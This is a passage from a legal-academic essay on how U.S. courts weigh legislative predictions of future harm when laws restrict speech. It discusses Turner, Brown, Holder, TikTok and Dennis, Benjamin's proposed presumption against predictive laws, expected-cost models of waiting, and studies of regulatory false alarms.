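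Her most damaging evidence came from individual markets. According to data before the U.S. Supreme Court, 499 of 504 local markets had at least as many commercial stations operating in 1992 as in 1987. The majority cited commercial stations that had lost revenue or reduced operations, but all but one were in markets where the number of stations had held steady or grown. The evidence of bankruptcies that impressed the majority referred repeatedly to the same 23 stations, which were apparently new.

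Of the evidence in the record, these market counts came closest to directly testing whether viewers without cable would lose stations. They went against the forecast but did not refute it, because Congress had predicted what would happen as cable companies grew and stopped holding back, and five years of growth could not rule that out. Under the majority's standard, O'Connor had to show that no reasonable legislator could have made the forecast, which is much harder than showing that it was probably wrong.

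O'Connor's argument about the 5,880 channels was stronger. The majority reasoned that cable companies would drop most of those stations without the rule, so the figure measured the law's benefit as well as its burden, and the two matched. Her dissent called this circular, because every law fits its purpose perfectly if a court treats whatever the law does as its purpose. Congress's aim was to keep viewers without cable from losing television service, and the number of channels reassigned does not show how many of those viewers would have lost any.

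### When the state bears the risk of uncertainty

California later tried to use *Turner* to defend a 2005 law that prohibited selling or renting certain violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the state could enforce the law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the law was invalid, five of them in an opinion by Justice Scalia.

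California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that under *Turner* it did not have to, because a legislature may predict such a link from competing studies. Scalia replied that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule. The California law restricted games because of what they depicted, so strict scrutiny applied. The state therefore had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. Scalia wrote that because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof will not suffice."

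The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Most of the studies were correlational, and a correlation might arise because aggressive children choose violent games. The effects were also small and brief. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." In other studies, children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes.

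Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effect sizes were about the same as for violence on television. He had also acknowledged finding the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* (rated suitable for everyone) or looked at a picture of a gun. California had not restricted any of these. It also let children have the prohibited games if a parent, aunt or uncle gave them the games. Scalia thought a legislature that believed its own forecast would not have written the law this way.

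Scalia wrote that the games may present a problem, but that the state had not proved it with the certainty that strict scrutiny requires. He also recalled that critics had blamed juvenile crime on dime novels, then on movies, radio dramas and comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that no home was secure while crime comics were on sale. This history is a reason to give the same prediction a low initial probability when somebody makes it about a new medium, although it is not evidence about video games themselves.

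Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, would have struck the law down on the narrower ground that its terms were too vague. He warned that a new technology may have effects "that will become apparent only with time," and that legislators may be better placed than judges to foresee them. Scalia replied that the studies were about the new technology and had failed to show enough. Justice Breyer dissented and, after doing his own research, would have upheld the law, though he could not say whether the studies supporting the law were right. The majority held that this admission was enough to decide the case against the state.

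In *Turner*, the same kind of doubt had helped the government. Suppose that half of the competent studies of a product find that it harms people and half find no harm. Under the *Turner* standard, the legislature may believe the first half, and a court will uphold a suitably tailored law. Under *Brown*, the state loses because it has not resolved the disagreement. When a court chooses the level of scrutiny, it therefore also decides who wins if the evidence is evenly divided, as evidence on predicted harms often is.

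The dispute in *Brown* was about causation, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2009) argues many free speech problems are in *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*. In some cases the causal link is clear. Burning a cross beside a Black family's home plainly causes fear, and the legal question is whether the state may punish speech for causing it. In other cases the first question is whether the speech causes the harm at all, such as whether publishing instructions for a bomb leads to more bombings, or whether cigarette advertisements lead to more smoking. Schauer points out that the claim in these cases is usually probabilistic, meaning that the speech raises the chance of the harm.

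That makes the state's task harder than it may appear. An investigator can sometimes trace one bombing to one manual, but to show that manuals in general make bombings more likely, the state must compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Schauer's title refers to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against a serious risk. *Brown* nearly reverses this principle, because the Court treated uncertainty as a reason to leave speech alone.

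### What raises or lowers the demand for proof

Under heightened scrutiny, courts require more evidence in some cases than in others. Even when a state restricts only commercial speech, such as advertising, it can lose if it offers no evidence. Kennedy's phrase about conjecture in *Turner* drew on *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993). In that case, Florida had banned accountants from soliciting business clients in person uninvited, fearing that accountants who did so would become less independent and might mislead clients. The state offered no studies and no examples from Florida or anywhere else, only a statement from a former head of the accountancy board. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 8–1.

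Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It*, the Court upheld a rule that barred lawyers from writing to victims for 30 days after an accident. The bar had studied the problem for two years and submitted surveys and complaints. The dissenters thought the study was poor, but five justices accepted it. So a state may need only modest proof to restrict commercial speech.

The amount of evidence a court requires also depends on how surprising the claim is. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the Court upheld Missouri's limits on campaign contributions, which were as low as $275 for some offices. The state had little evidence that large donations were corrupting its politics, beyond a legislator's statement, some newspaper reports and a popular vote in favor of limits. Justice Souter wrote that the evidence needed "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of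 the justification." The danger of corruption from large contributions was neither new nor implausible, so a little evidence was enough.

This is partly sensible, because a familiar claim usually has evidence behind it from earlier cases. But judges decide what is plausible, and a danger from a new technology is novel almost by definition. A law can also fail when the predicted harm is familiar. In *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the government defended a limit on using contributions raised after an election to repay a candidate's loans to their own campaign. Most states had no such limit, which allowed the kind of comparison that was missing for cable television, and the government could not point to a single case of corruption that had resulted. The Court struck the limit down.

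Courts demand even less proof of a predicted harm when national security is at stake. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach members of one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court accepted that the law restricted their speech because of its content and applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny, but still upheld the law by six votes to three.

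The government in *Holder* again relied on a causal chain. Peaceful help might free the group's resources for violence, give it legitimacy that helps it recruit, and strain relations with allies such as Turkey. Breyer objected in dissent that the government had no real evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would have these effects. Roberts answered for the majority that in this field "conclusions must often be based on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." The law was preventive, he wrote, and the government did not have to connect every piece of the puzzle before courts gave weight to its conclusions. Except by subject matter, this is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, in which the Court a year later rejected California's prediction even though the state offered at least some experiments.

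In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court relied openly on a harm that might never have happened. Congress had ordered the video app TikTok to leave the American market unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared, among other things, that China would make ByteDance hand over data on some 170 million American users. TikTok argued that this was unlikely because China had better ways to spy. The justices unanimously upheld the law a week after hearing argument. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and they used intermediate scrutiny.

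The Court quoted *Turner* on deference to Congress's predictions. It held that the government could reasonably infer from China's long record of collecting data on Americans that China might use ByteDance to obtain this data, even if it had never done so. The Court did not rest its decision on the government's other argument, that China could secretly manipulate what users saw. That argument was more closely tied to the content of speech and might have called for stricter review.

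*TikTok* also confirms that *Turner* is still good law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* records that a cable company had asked the Court to overrule both *Turner* decisions, but the Court declined to hear that case in 2010. Deference on security has limits, however. In 1971, the government lost its case over the Pentagon Papers, a classified study.

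Two more recent rulings changed which laws receive strict scrutiny. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices held that the law burdened adults only incidentally and applied intermediate scrutiny, while three would have applied strict scrutiny. Texas did not have to prove harm with studies. The Court had explained in *Brown* that minors have no First Amendment right to material that is obscene for children, so a legislature's belief that it harms them need only be "not irrational." Violent games were not in that category, and *Paxton* did not overrule *Brown*. *Chiles*, the 2026 decision on conversion therapy, instead raised the level of scrutiny. Neither ruling abandoned the approach to evidence in *Turner* or *Brown*.

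### Predictions that judges make

Judges also make predictions when they decide these cases. For example, a court that holds that a law will discourage debate is predicting how speakers will react. The legal scholar Brent Ferguson argues that the Supreme Court makes such predictions often and with little evidence. According to an abstract of his article posted on Election Law Blog, courts came under pressure to support their general factual claims with data, and the Court often avoided that pressure by recasting the claims as predictions. In one of Ferguson's examples, the Court asserted that a law regulating newspapers would discourage political discussion, even though the law had been in force for years and the Court could have asked whether it had done so.

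Ferguson contends that these predictions are often wrong and that lower courts keep following them after the facts have changed. Many come from judges themselves or from outside groups that file briefs, so the parties may never get to contest them. He recommends that courts avoid unnecessary predictions, send cases back for more facts, or issue provisional decisions that are open to a new challenge if a forecast fails. The Court sent *Turner* back for more facts in 1994. This took nearly three years, but the justices who ruled in 1997 knew how many channels had changed hands, which nobody could have told them in 1994. A provisional decision would go further and allow a prediction to be tested by experience, as Stevens had in mind, at least where a mistake can be undone.

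The table sets out the main cases, with *Beach*, the 1993 ruling on satellite dishes, as the baseline.

| Case | Test | Burden of proof | Deference to the prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beach* (1993) | Rational basis | Challengers must disprove every conceivable reason | Nearly total | Law upheld |
| *Edenfield* (1993) | Intermediate, commercial speech | State must show a real harm | Little, as the state had no studies or examples | Ban struck down |
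| *Turner* (1994) | Intermediate | Government must show a real harm and a suitable remedy | Substantial, but the record was too thin | Sent back for more facts |
| *Turner* (1997) | Intermediate | Government needs reasonable inferences from substantial evidence | Substantial, even where evidence conflicts | Law upheld, 5–4 |
| *Shrink Missouri* (2000) | Heightened, for contribution limits | State needs less evidence for a familiar, plausible claim | Considerable | Limits upheld |
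| *Holder* (2010) | Stricter than intermediate | Government must justify the law, but without "hard proof" | Great, on national security | Law upheld |
| *Brown* (2011) | Strict | State must prove an actual problem and bears the risk of uncertainty | Almost none | Law struck down |
| *TikTok* (2025) | Intermediate, assumed to apply | Government needs a reasonable inference from substantial evidence | Substantial, though the harm might never have occurred | Law upheld |
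| *Paxton* (2025) | Intermediate | State must justify the burden on adults | Harm to minors largely taken as settled | Law upheld |

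## The argument for stricter review of laws against future harms

When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cable rule in 1997, it ruled that Congress did not have to wait for the whole harm to occur. Three years later, in the *Michigan Law Review*, Benjamin argued that Congress should usually wait if the law burdens speech. He proposed a presumption against such laws that a court would set aside only if it found for itself that substantial and irreparable harm was likely.

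The call for governments to act early is old. James Landis, a central figure in designing the regulatory agencies of the 1930s, warned that private companies would outmaneuver any government that moved more slowly than they did. In a similar debate in 2000, some people wanted to make cable companies open their lines to competing internet providers, although the harm they feared from closed lines had not yet occurred.

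Benjamin agrees that if anyone should try to prevent future problems, it is legislatures, because they can hold hearings on any subject, while federal courts must wait for someone to bring a case about an injury. His argument is about how closely a court should later examine the legislature's forecast.

### Why speech, and why forecasts

The Constitution gives legislatures wide latitude to restrict what an oil company does. The argument for stricter review is that they should have less latitude when they single out companies that produce or carry speech, because speech is a distinctive kind of good and governments have an incentive to limit it. Benjamin takes both points from earlier writers and does not try to prove them again.

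Benjamin recognizes that if every rule for an internet company received heightened scrutiny, judges could use free speech as a reason to overrule economic laws they dislike. Lawyers associate this kind of judging with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Benjamin thinks the worry is strongest when a rule has nothing to do with expression, and he allows that a limit on working hours at internet companies might not need heightened scrutiny. The worry is much weaker when the legislature regulates speech itself or a means of communicating it.

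The government's incentive to limit speech matters more when the harm is in the future. Officials who want to quiet their critics need a respectable reason, and a prediction of harm is easy to offer because little has happened yet that could contradict it.

The argument also holds only if a forecast of harm differs from a legislature's other findings. One objection is that legislators make predictions about every law. Even the Communications Decency Act, which addressed a present harm, depended on a prediction that criminal penalties would keep pornography from minors.

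One argument for stricter review is that a law against a predicted harm depends on two forecasts, that the harm will occur and that the law will reduce it. If a penalty has a 60% chance of reducing a harm that already exists, it has only a 30% chance of reducing one that has a 50% chance of ever occurring.

A better reply is that people can see when Congress is wrong about the remedy for a present harm, because the harm continues. But nobody can tell when Congress is wrong about whether a harm was coming, as with the fish that survived the pesticide ban. Benjamin discusses a law's other predictions separately, after predictions of harm.

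A harder objection to answer is that present harms can be just as difficult to prove, as California found when it tried to restrict violent video games. Courts do not always require proof of present harms either. According to Lee, in *Manipulating Legislative Facts*, the Supreme Court lets legislatures act on unproven assumptions when they regulate categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

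This objection defeats any rule that depends only on whether the harm is present or future. But the timing does affect how a legislature can resolve its doubts. If children are already playing the games, researchers can study them now, though any harm continues while the legislature waits for the results. If the harm has not begun, there may be nothing to study yet, and the legislature may have to wait to find out. A legislature therefore gains most from waiting when the harm has not started and would be visible if it did.

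### What "provable" adds

Benjamin therefore limits his conclusion to harms that are "predictive but provable." The limit makes sense if the reason for waiting is that events will show who was right. In the dispute over cable internet, regulators could have left the lines closed for a few years and then checked prices and how many independent providers had survived.

If "provable" means testable by waiting, the presumption does not apply to a prediction that a new medium will "coarsen public life," because a legislature that waited would not learn whether the prediction was true. Legislatures would then have a strange incentive to make vague predictions, since a committee could avoid the presumption by predicting a decline in culture instead of the closure of 50 stations within five years.

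If courts made legislatures wait for the results of testable forecasts, they would need another rule for forecasts too vague to test. Courts already require that a harm be real and not conjectural, and a vague forecast would usually fail that requirement. A legislature relying on one would therefore need other evidence that the danger is real.

The combination disadvantages laws based on forecasts that are precise and possibly true but too expensive to check, like Weinberg's estimate of what low-level radiation does to mice. Waiting does not help a legislature that relies on such a forecast, because the legislature may never have proof to offer. That result is tolerable for most restrictions on speech but less tolerable if the harm would be enormous, so the presumption needs an exception.

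### Harm that nobody can undo

Benjamin's exception applies only when "effectively irreparable substantial harm" is likely, not merely possible. A permanent but trivial loss does not qualify.

"Irreparable" is hard to define. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. A television station that stops broadcasting for a year has lost that year's broadcasts forever, even if it later returns. If this were enough, every harm would qualify for the exception and the presumption would have no effect. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a narrower meaning that courts could use. A loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what can be done is not enough. Judges would still have to decide what is enough, and they might disagree about a town that lost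 its only station and got a different one three years later.

Restricting speech also causes losses that nobody can undo. As Hinkey (2025) explains in an article on gun rights, courts presume that a First Amendment violation is irreparable when deciding whether to block a law temporarily, partly because of the "chilling effect," in which people keep quiet for fear of a penalty. If a law discourages a newspaper from reporting on a candidate before an election, a court that strikes it down the next year acts too late for the story to inform voters. Such losses are also hard to detect, because newspapers don't usually disclose which stories they decided not to write. A mistaken restriction can therefore do permanent damage, as can a mistaken delay, and a fair comparison has to count both.

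### What waiting is worth

Economists have a standard way of comparing acting now with waiting. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* credits Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher with showing in 1974 that it can be worth waiting for more information before making an irreversible decision. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) applies the idea to legislation, comparing passing a law to investing in a factory. Lawmakers cannot recover what they spend if the law turns out to be a mistake, they are unsure what it will achieve, and they could act later, although they would forgo the law's benefits in the meantime.

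A simple example shows what this implies for Benjamin's rule. Suppose a legislature thinks a new communications service has a probability p = 0.2 of causing a serious harm. It can restrict the service now, or it can wait two years, by which time it will know whether the harm is real. The harm would have a size of H = 100, in whatever units the legislature uses to compare losses, and a share r of it could never be undone. Restricting the service for those two years would prevent the harm completely but would cause a loss of C = 10.

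If the harm is real, the legislature would have a law in force after the two years whichever choice it had made, so the example doesn't need to include the burden of restricting the service after that. The full loss of 10 counts because none of it can be undone: people can't recover the speech they would have produced in those two years.

If the legislature waits, it suffers a permanent loss only if the harm comes, and only to the extent that nobody can undo it. The expected cost of waiting is

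p × r × H = 0.2 × r × 100 = 20r.

If a tenth of the harm is permanent, waiting leads to a loss of 2 and restricting to a loss of 10, so the legislature should wait. If all of it is permanent, the loss from waiting rises to 20 and the legislature should act. The losses are equal when half the harm is permanent. Since the probability and size of the harm are the same in each case, the answer depends entirely on how much of the harm is reversible. Benjamin's exception also depends mainly on reversibility.

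So far the example assumes that the legislature will repeal the law after two years if the harm was never coming. But if the law has been in force, nobody will have found out whether it was needed, and it may stay on the books for decades. Suppose that this costs another S = 15 whenever the harm was never coming, which has a probability of 80%. Acting now then costs

C + (1 − p) × S = 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 22.

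The loss from waiting is at most 20, so waiting is now the better choice even if all of the harm is permanent. But the margin is small. If the harm were 115 instead of 100, the loss from waiting would be 23 and the legislature should act.

An expiry date would reduce S, because the legislature would have to vote again to keep the law. But after the two years, legislators would know little more about the danger than when they passed the law, unless they let it lapse and watched what happened.

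The legislature also may not know that p is 20%. Kent and Denning (2015), in *Judicial Doctrine as Risk Regulation*, describe a distinction that scholars of regulation draw between risk, where decision-makers know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. A new technology usually involves uncertainty in this sense. The calculation can still help, because it shows how likely the harm would have to be before early action made sense. The two choices cost the same when

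p = (C + S) / (rH + S).

If all of the harm is permanent, the formula gives 25/115, or about 22%. A court would then need to decide only whether the probability was above or below that figure. If a tenth of the harm is permanent, the formula gives 25/25, or 100%, so the legislature should wait unless the harm is certain.

### When waiting teaches nothing

All of this depends on the legislature learning the truth during the two years. If the harm were invisible, such as a slow change in people's beliefs that nobody could trace to the new service, a legislature that waited would learn nothing. It also could not undo the reversible part of the harm, because nobody would know the harm had happened. The expected harm from leaving the service alone would then be p × H = 20, whatever the value of r.

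When r = 0.1 and outdated laws carry no cost, waiting costs 2 if it brings knowledge and 20 if it does not, while acting now costs 10. Acting now is therefore better if waiting brings no knowledge. If S is included, acting costs 22, slightly more than leaving the service alone. But that would be a reason never to pass the law, and the legislature would gain nothing by calling its inaction a test.

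In practice, waiting may not reveal the harm in time. If q is the probability that it does, and a tenth of the harm is permanent even then, the expected loss from waiting is 20 × (1 − 0.9q). Without S, this is less than 10 only if q is greater than about 56%. So a presumption in favor of waiting should be strongest where the government can say what it would measure and when.

A legislature can raise q by paying for research. Congress responded to claims about acid rain damage by authorizing a ten-year research program. The program's 1996 assessment found no known damage to most American forests, but it found harm to some very sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high elevations. If legislators had only waited, they would have struggled to tell the two groups apart.

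### Delay can entrench an industry

People who favor early action often reply that a legislature may not be able to act later. By the time the harm is clear, companies will have built networks, hired lobbyists and won customers who do not want to give up the product. Benjamin himself counts the legislature's greater leverage early on as a reason to act first.

To include this cost in the example, suppose that a law passed after two years would cost E more than the same law passed now, because companies would have to rebuild what they had built. This cost arises only if the harm is real, so the expected cost of waiting becomes p × (rH + E). If a tenth of the harm is permanent and outdated laws cost nothing, E would have to reach 40, four times the cost of the two-year restriction, before acting early was as good as waiting. If outdated laws cost 15, E would have to reach 100.

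Some industries may be that hard to change, but others are not, so a government that relies on this argument should have to show why acting later would be so much harder. The argument is strongest when the industry could block the later law, because the harm would then be permanent even though a legislature could undo it in theory. A court could reasonably treat such a harm as "effectively" irreparable.

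Early laws can also entrench companies. Large firms can afford lawyers to comply with a complicated rule and lobbyists to shape it, while a small competitor may never enter the market. A legislature that acts early to keep an industry from becoming hard to change may therefore entrench whichever companies are largest at the time.

Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treat imprecision as a kind of flexibility. In their model, waiting is more valuable when the rule is more precise, so lawmakers can sometimes pass a looser rule now, instead of delaying, and let its meaning develop. A general duty to take reasonable care, for example, is less likely to become obsolete than a list of technical requirements. Loose rules work less well for speech, because people who cannot tell what a law forbids will avoid saying things that it allows. Laws that regulate speech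 therefore have to be precise, which in this model makes waiting more valuable.

### Who decides whether the harm is irreparable

A legislature that wants to act early can declare that the harm will be irreparable. If courts deferred to that declaration, the presumption against predictive harms would accomplish very little, so Benjamin wants the court to reach its own conclusion. He argues that nobody can have confidence in the predictions of either courts or legislatures, and that the presumption favors "redundancy," so that a law survives only if both see the danger.

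Suppose a legislature wrongly predicts irreparable harm in 30% of the cases where none is coming, and a court makes the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 9% of those cases. But if each recognizes 80% of the real dangers, both will recognize only 64% of them, so more than a third of justified laws would fail. Requiring the court to agree therefore reduces mistaken restrictions but increases mistaken delays. Both effects shrink if the court listens to the same experts as the legislature, because the two will then tend to be right or wrong together.

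Parker (2020) would let courts defer to a legislature's factual findings only if its procedures show that it took fact-finding seriously. Many scholars think legislatures know more than courts. Ferejohn (2010) describes "many-minds" arguments, which hold that elected branches can sometimes make better-informed decisions than a few judges because they draw on the judgment of more people. Parker accepts that a properly motivated legislature is the best finder of facts, but doubts that legislatures are usually so motivated. On subjects such as abortion and free speech, legislators may feel compelled to give voters the facts they want to hear, and when a law might not survive in court, they have a reason to shape their findings so that it does.

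Borgmann (2009), in *Rethinking Judicial Deference to Legislative Fact-Finding*, argues that federal trial courts produce a better record than legislatures when controversial or minority rights are at stake, and uses indecency on the internet as one example. An essay in Law & Liberty adds that judges often have richer information, because a legislature must predict what a law might do, while the parties to a lawsuit can present thousands of pages on what it did.

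Courts' advantage in finding facts mostly disappears when the harm is only predicted. A judge who reviews a law against pollution can look at evidence of sick people and dead fish. If the feared harm has not happened, the judge has the same forecasts as the legislature and usually less time to study them. The claim that courts find facts better is therefore weakest for the laws that concern Benjamin, and his argument is stronger because it does not rely on that claim. He needs only the more modest claim that two fallible checks are better than one when the government wants to restrict speech.

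The Supreme Court has not settled when to defer to Congress's fact-finding. *Deference to Congressional Fact-Finding in Rights-Enforcing and Rights-Limiting Legislation* (Araiza, 2013) complains that the Court recites platitudes about Congress's expertise when it wants to defer, and about its own authority over the Constitution when it does not.

The idea that judges should make their own forecasts of harm is hardest to defend in emergencies. Adler (2023) recounts that government agencies adopted measures against COVID-19 in 2020, when they could not yet have understood the virus well. Some of the measures limited religious worship or access to abortion, and courts sometimes had to choose between deferring to the agency and protecting the right. The evidence improved every month, but waiting for it might have led to deaths that earlier measures would have prevented. A judge who had to rule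 within days could hardly form a separate opinion about how the disease spread.

Stephenson (2008), in *The Price of Public Action*, suggests that when the government knows more than the courts do, courts can make a constitutionally doubtful law harder to enact, for instance by requiring more elaborate findings, without deciding the factual question themselves. A legislature that believes its forecast should be willing to undertake the studies and hearings, while one looking for a pretext may not be. This approach screens out forecasts that legislators do not believe, but it does not catch sincere mistakes. Benjamin's approach is also aimed at forecasts that legislators believe too easily.

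Kent and Denning see constitutional tests in general as precautions against the risk that officials will violate the Constitution. On this view, a presumption against laws that restrict speech is a kind of precautionary principle that guards against the government. Someone who wants to ban a dangerous publication before it does any damage and someone who wants to stop the ban can therefore both appeal to caution. Deciding which of them it supports requires estimating how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does.

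### Laws that came too early

The evidence on this is poor, and much of it comes from people who set out to find one kind of mistake. One recent example, Dickinson (2026), favors restraint. He argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have produced the same sequence of wonder, fear and legislation. His other examples include magazines, elevators and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against unauthorized access to computers.

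Dickinson thinks such laws do lasting damage. They can lock in an early version of the technology, discourage experiments and protect established companies, which are organized well enough to influence the rules. They also become outdated, because rulemaking in the United States is now so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid revising rules when circumstances change, which lawyers call ossification. In terms of the earlier example, he is arguing that S is large. He would rely mainly on existing general laws, such as those that prohibit fraud or let injured people sue. Because these laws are applied after an injury, courts do not have to predict which injuries a technology will cause.

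Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but maintains that "more often" it goes further than anyone can justify. A series of historical examples can't establish how often this happens. A historian who looks for overreactions will find them, and will have less reason to write about early laws that worked, which may have left nothing dramatic to describe. There is also no count of technologies that legislatures later regretted leaving alone. He cites a list of more than 150 AI bills proposed in a single two-year Congress as a sign of the urge to legislate. But bills are only proposals, and if most of them fail, the list could equally be evidence that Congress is good at resisting that urge.

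### Alarms that turned out to be false

Hansen and Tickner come to nearly the opposite conclusion about health and environmental rules in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They examined 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and found that only four were false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale), that the risk was not there.

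Their list classifies 28 of the others as real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. In 32 cases the science was still unsettled. Regulators had never acted in another 11, including Bendectin, the drug in the *Daubert* case. In seven cases the critics had considered only one of several possible harms, and in six the problem was that reducing one risk would have increased another.

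The paper concludes that fear of false alarms is "misplaced," but its figures do not quite support this. The 32 unsettled cases are not evidence that regulators were right, and if all of them proved harmless, there could be 36 false alarms instead of four. It is also very hard to show with high confidence that something is safe, for the reasons that made Weinberg's mouse experiment impossible, so few cases will meet a strict standard of proof for false alarms.

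In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made a related criticism of the study's original version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). He argued that they had labeled many uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said, for example, that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and had treated claimed statistical associations as known causes. If Cox is right, some of the 28 risks classed as real belong in the unsettled group, and the possible number of false alarms is even higher.

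A further problem is that most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so they are not a sample of all precautionary rules. The critics may have missed better examples, and unnecessary bans that everyone still believes were necessary would have been especially hard to find. No one can compare the four false alarms with the number of warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The agency's first report on the subject contained only ignored warnings selected by its editors, who had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples.

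To explain why bad rules survive, Dickinson cites the legal scholar Thomas McGarity on how slow American rulemaking has become. Hansen and Tickner cite him on the same point to help explain why agencies so rarely regulate something harmless in the first place. Both could be right, in which case early mistakes are uncommon but last a long time.

Hansen and Tickner study chemicals, diseases and radiation, while many of Dickinson's examples, like the comic books and dime novels in *Brown*, are about what people read and watch. Warnings about physical hazards may have been right more often than warnings about new media. That would support Benjamin's position that courts should be suspicious of early laws against speech but not of early laws in general. But nobody has measured the accuracy of both kinds of warning in the same way, so this difference remains a plausible guess.

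### What a false alarm costs

The four confirmed false alarms give some idea of the consequences of mistaken early action. None involved a ban on speech, though one required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The most expensive began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

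About 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the program. The epidemic never came. The federal government spent over $100 million on the program and another $83 million on compensation.

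One scientific adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) similarly recommends that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how likely it is, they buy an "option" to prevent it later. Such an option is worth buying only if people can use it in time, and officials rejected the adviser's proposal because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, since in 1957 flu had arrived earlier than expected and only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before the major outbreaks.

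Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong given what scientists knew in 1976. They also suggest that governments can correct excessive regulation quickly, which would make S small. The swine flu program fits this, since it was over within a year, but food irradiation, another of their four cases, does not. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food, and it did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. The end of the flu season would show whether the swine flu forecast was right, but there was no set date for testing the fear about irradiated food, and it took some 400 animal studies and an international review to overcome it.

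## When a grave and irreversible harm justifies acting before proof

Benjamin would let a legislature restrict speech early if substantial and irreparable harm is likely. Many of the most debated harms would not meet that condition, because they would be enormous and permanent but probably won't happen. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court let the size of a danger make up for its improbability, but in 1969 it adopted a test for advocacy in which size makes no difference. In 1979 a federal judge worried about the hydrogen bomb again took the size of the danger into account.

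### Gravity discounted by improbability

In 1948 federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 law that made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force or to organize a group that did so. The prosecutors accused them of conspiring to organize a party that would teach and advocate revolution, not of attempting one. After a nine-month trial, a jury convicted all eleven defendants, and all but one received five years in prison.

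Courts at the time generally let the government punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger," a phrase Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced in 1919. This was a problem for the prosecutors, who had offered no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution, according to *Dennis v. United States*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. Learned Hand, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*. He concluded that courts should decide whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies restricting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger.

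This is a calculation of expected loss. If P is the probability of the harm, G its gravity and B the burden on speech, a court should allow the restriction when P × G is greater than B. Hand had proposed much the same test in 1947 for deciding whether a barge owner had been careless.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula and said that the government need not "wait until the putsch is about to be executed." He also made the formula easier to satisfy by counting any attempted overthrow as the evil, even one that was sure to fail. As evidence of danger he cited the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and the tense state of foreign relations. Vinson dismissed the fact that three years had passed without an attempt, because he believed the group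 had been ready to make one. It is hard to see how the defendants could have refuted such a forecast.

Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but refused to use the formula. To apply it, he wrote, judges would have to predict how well Communist propaganda would work, when the party would think the time was right and how fast the existing government would decay. He rejected any doctrine that required "a prophecy of that sort in the guise of a legal decision," and thought the judges' answers would only reflect their own politics. He relied instead on the law of conspiracy, which punishes an agreement to commit a crime even if the plan is unlikely to work. He doubted that the convictions would do much to stop Communism.

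Hand's formula does not separately account for when a harm would occur. A danger forty years away counts as much as one next week if it is equally grave and equally probable. Vinson also applied the formula by comparing acting now with never acting. A government that compares acting now with acting later may find that it can safely wait even when the expected harm is large. A court could include this in the formula by holding that a restriction is not yet necessary while the government can safely wait, but Vinson did not.

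### Imminent and likely

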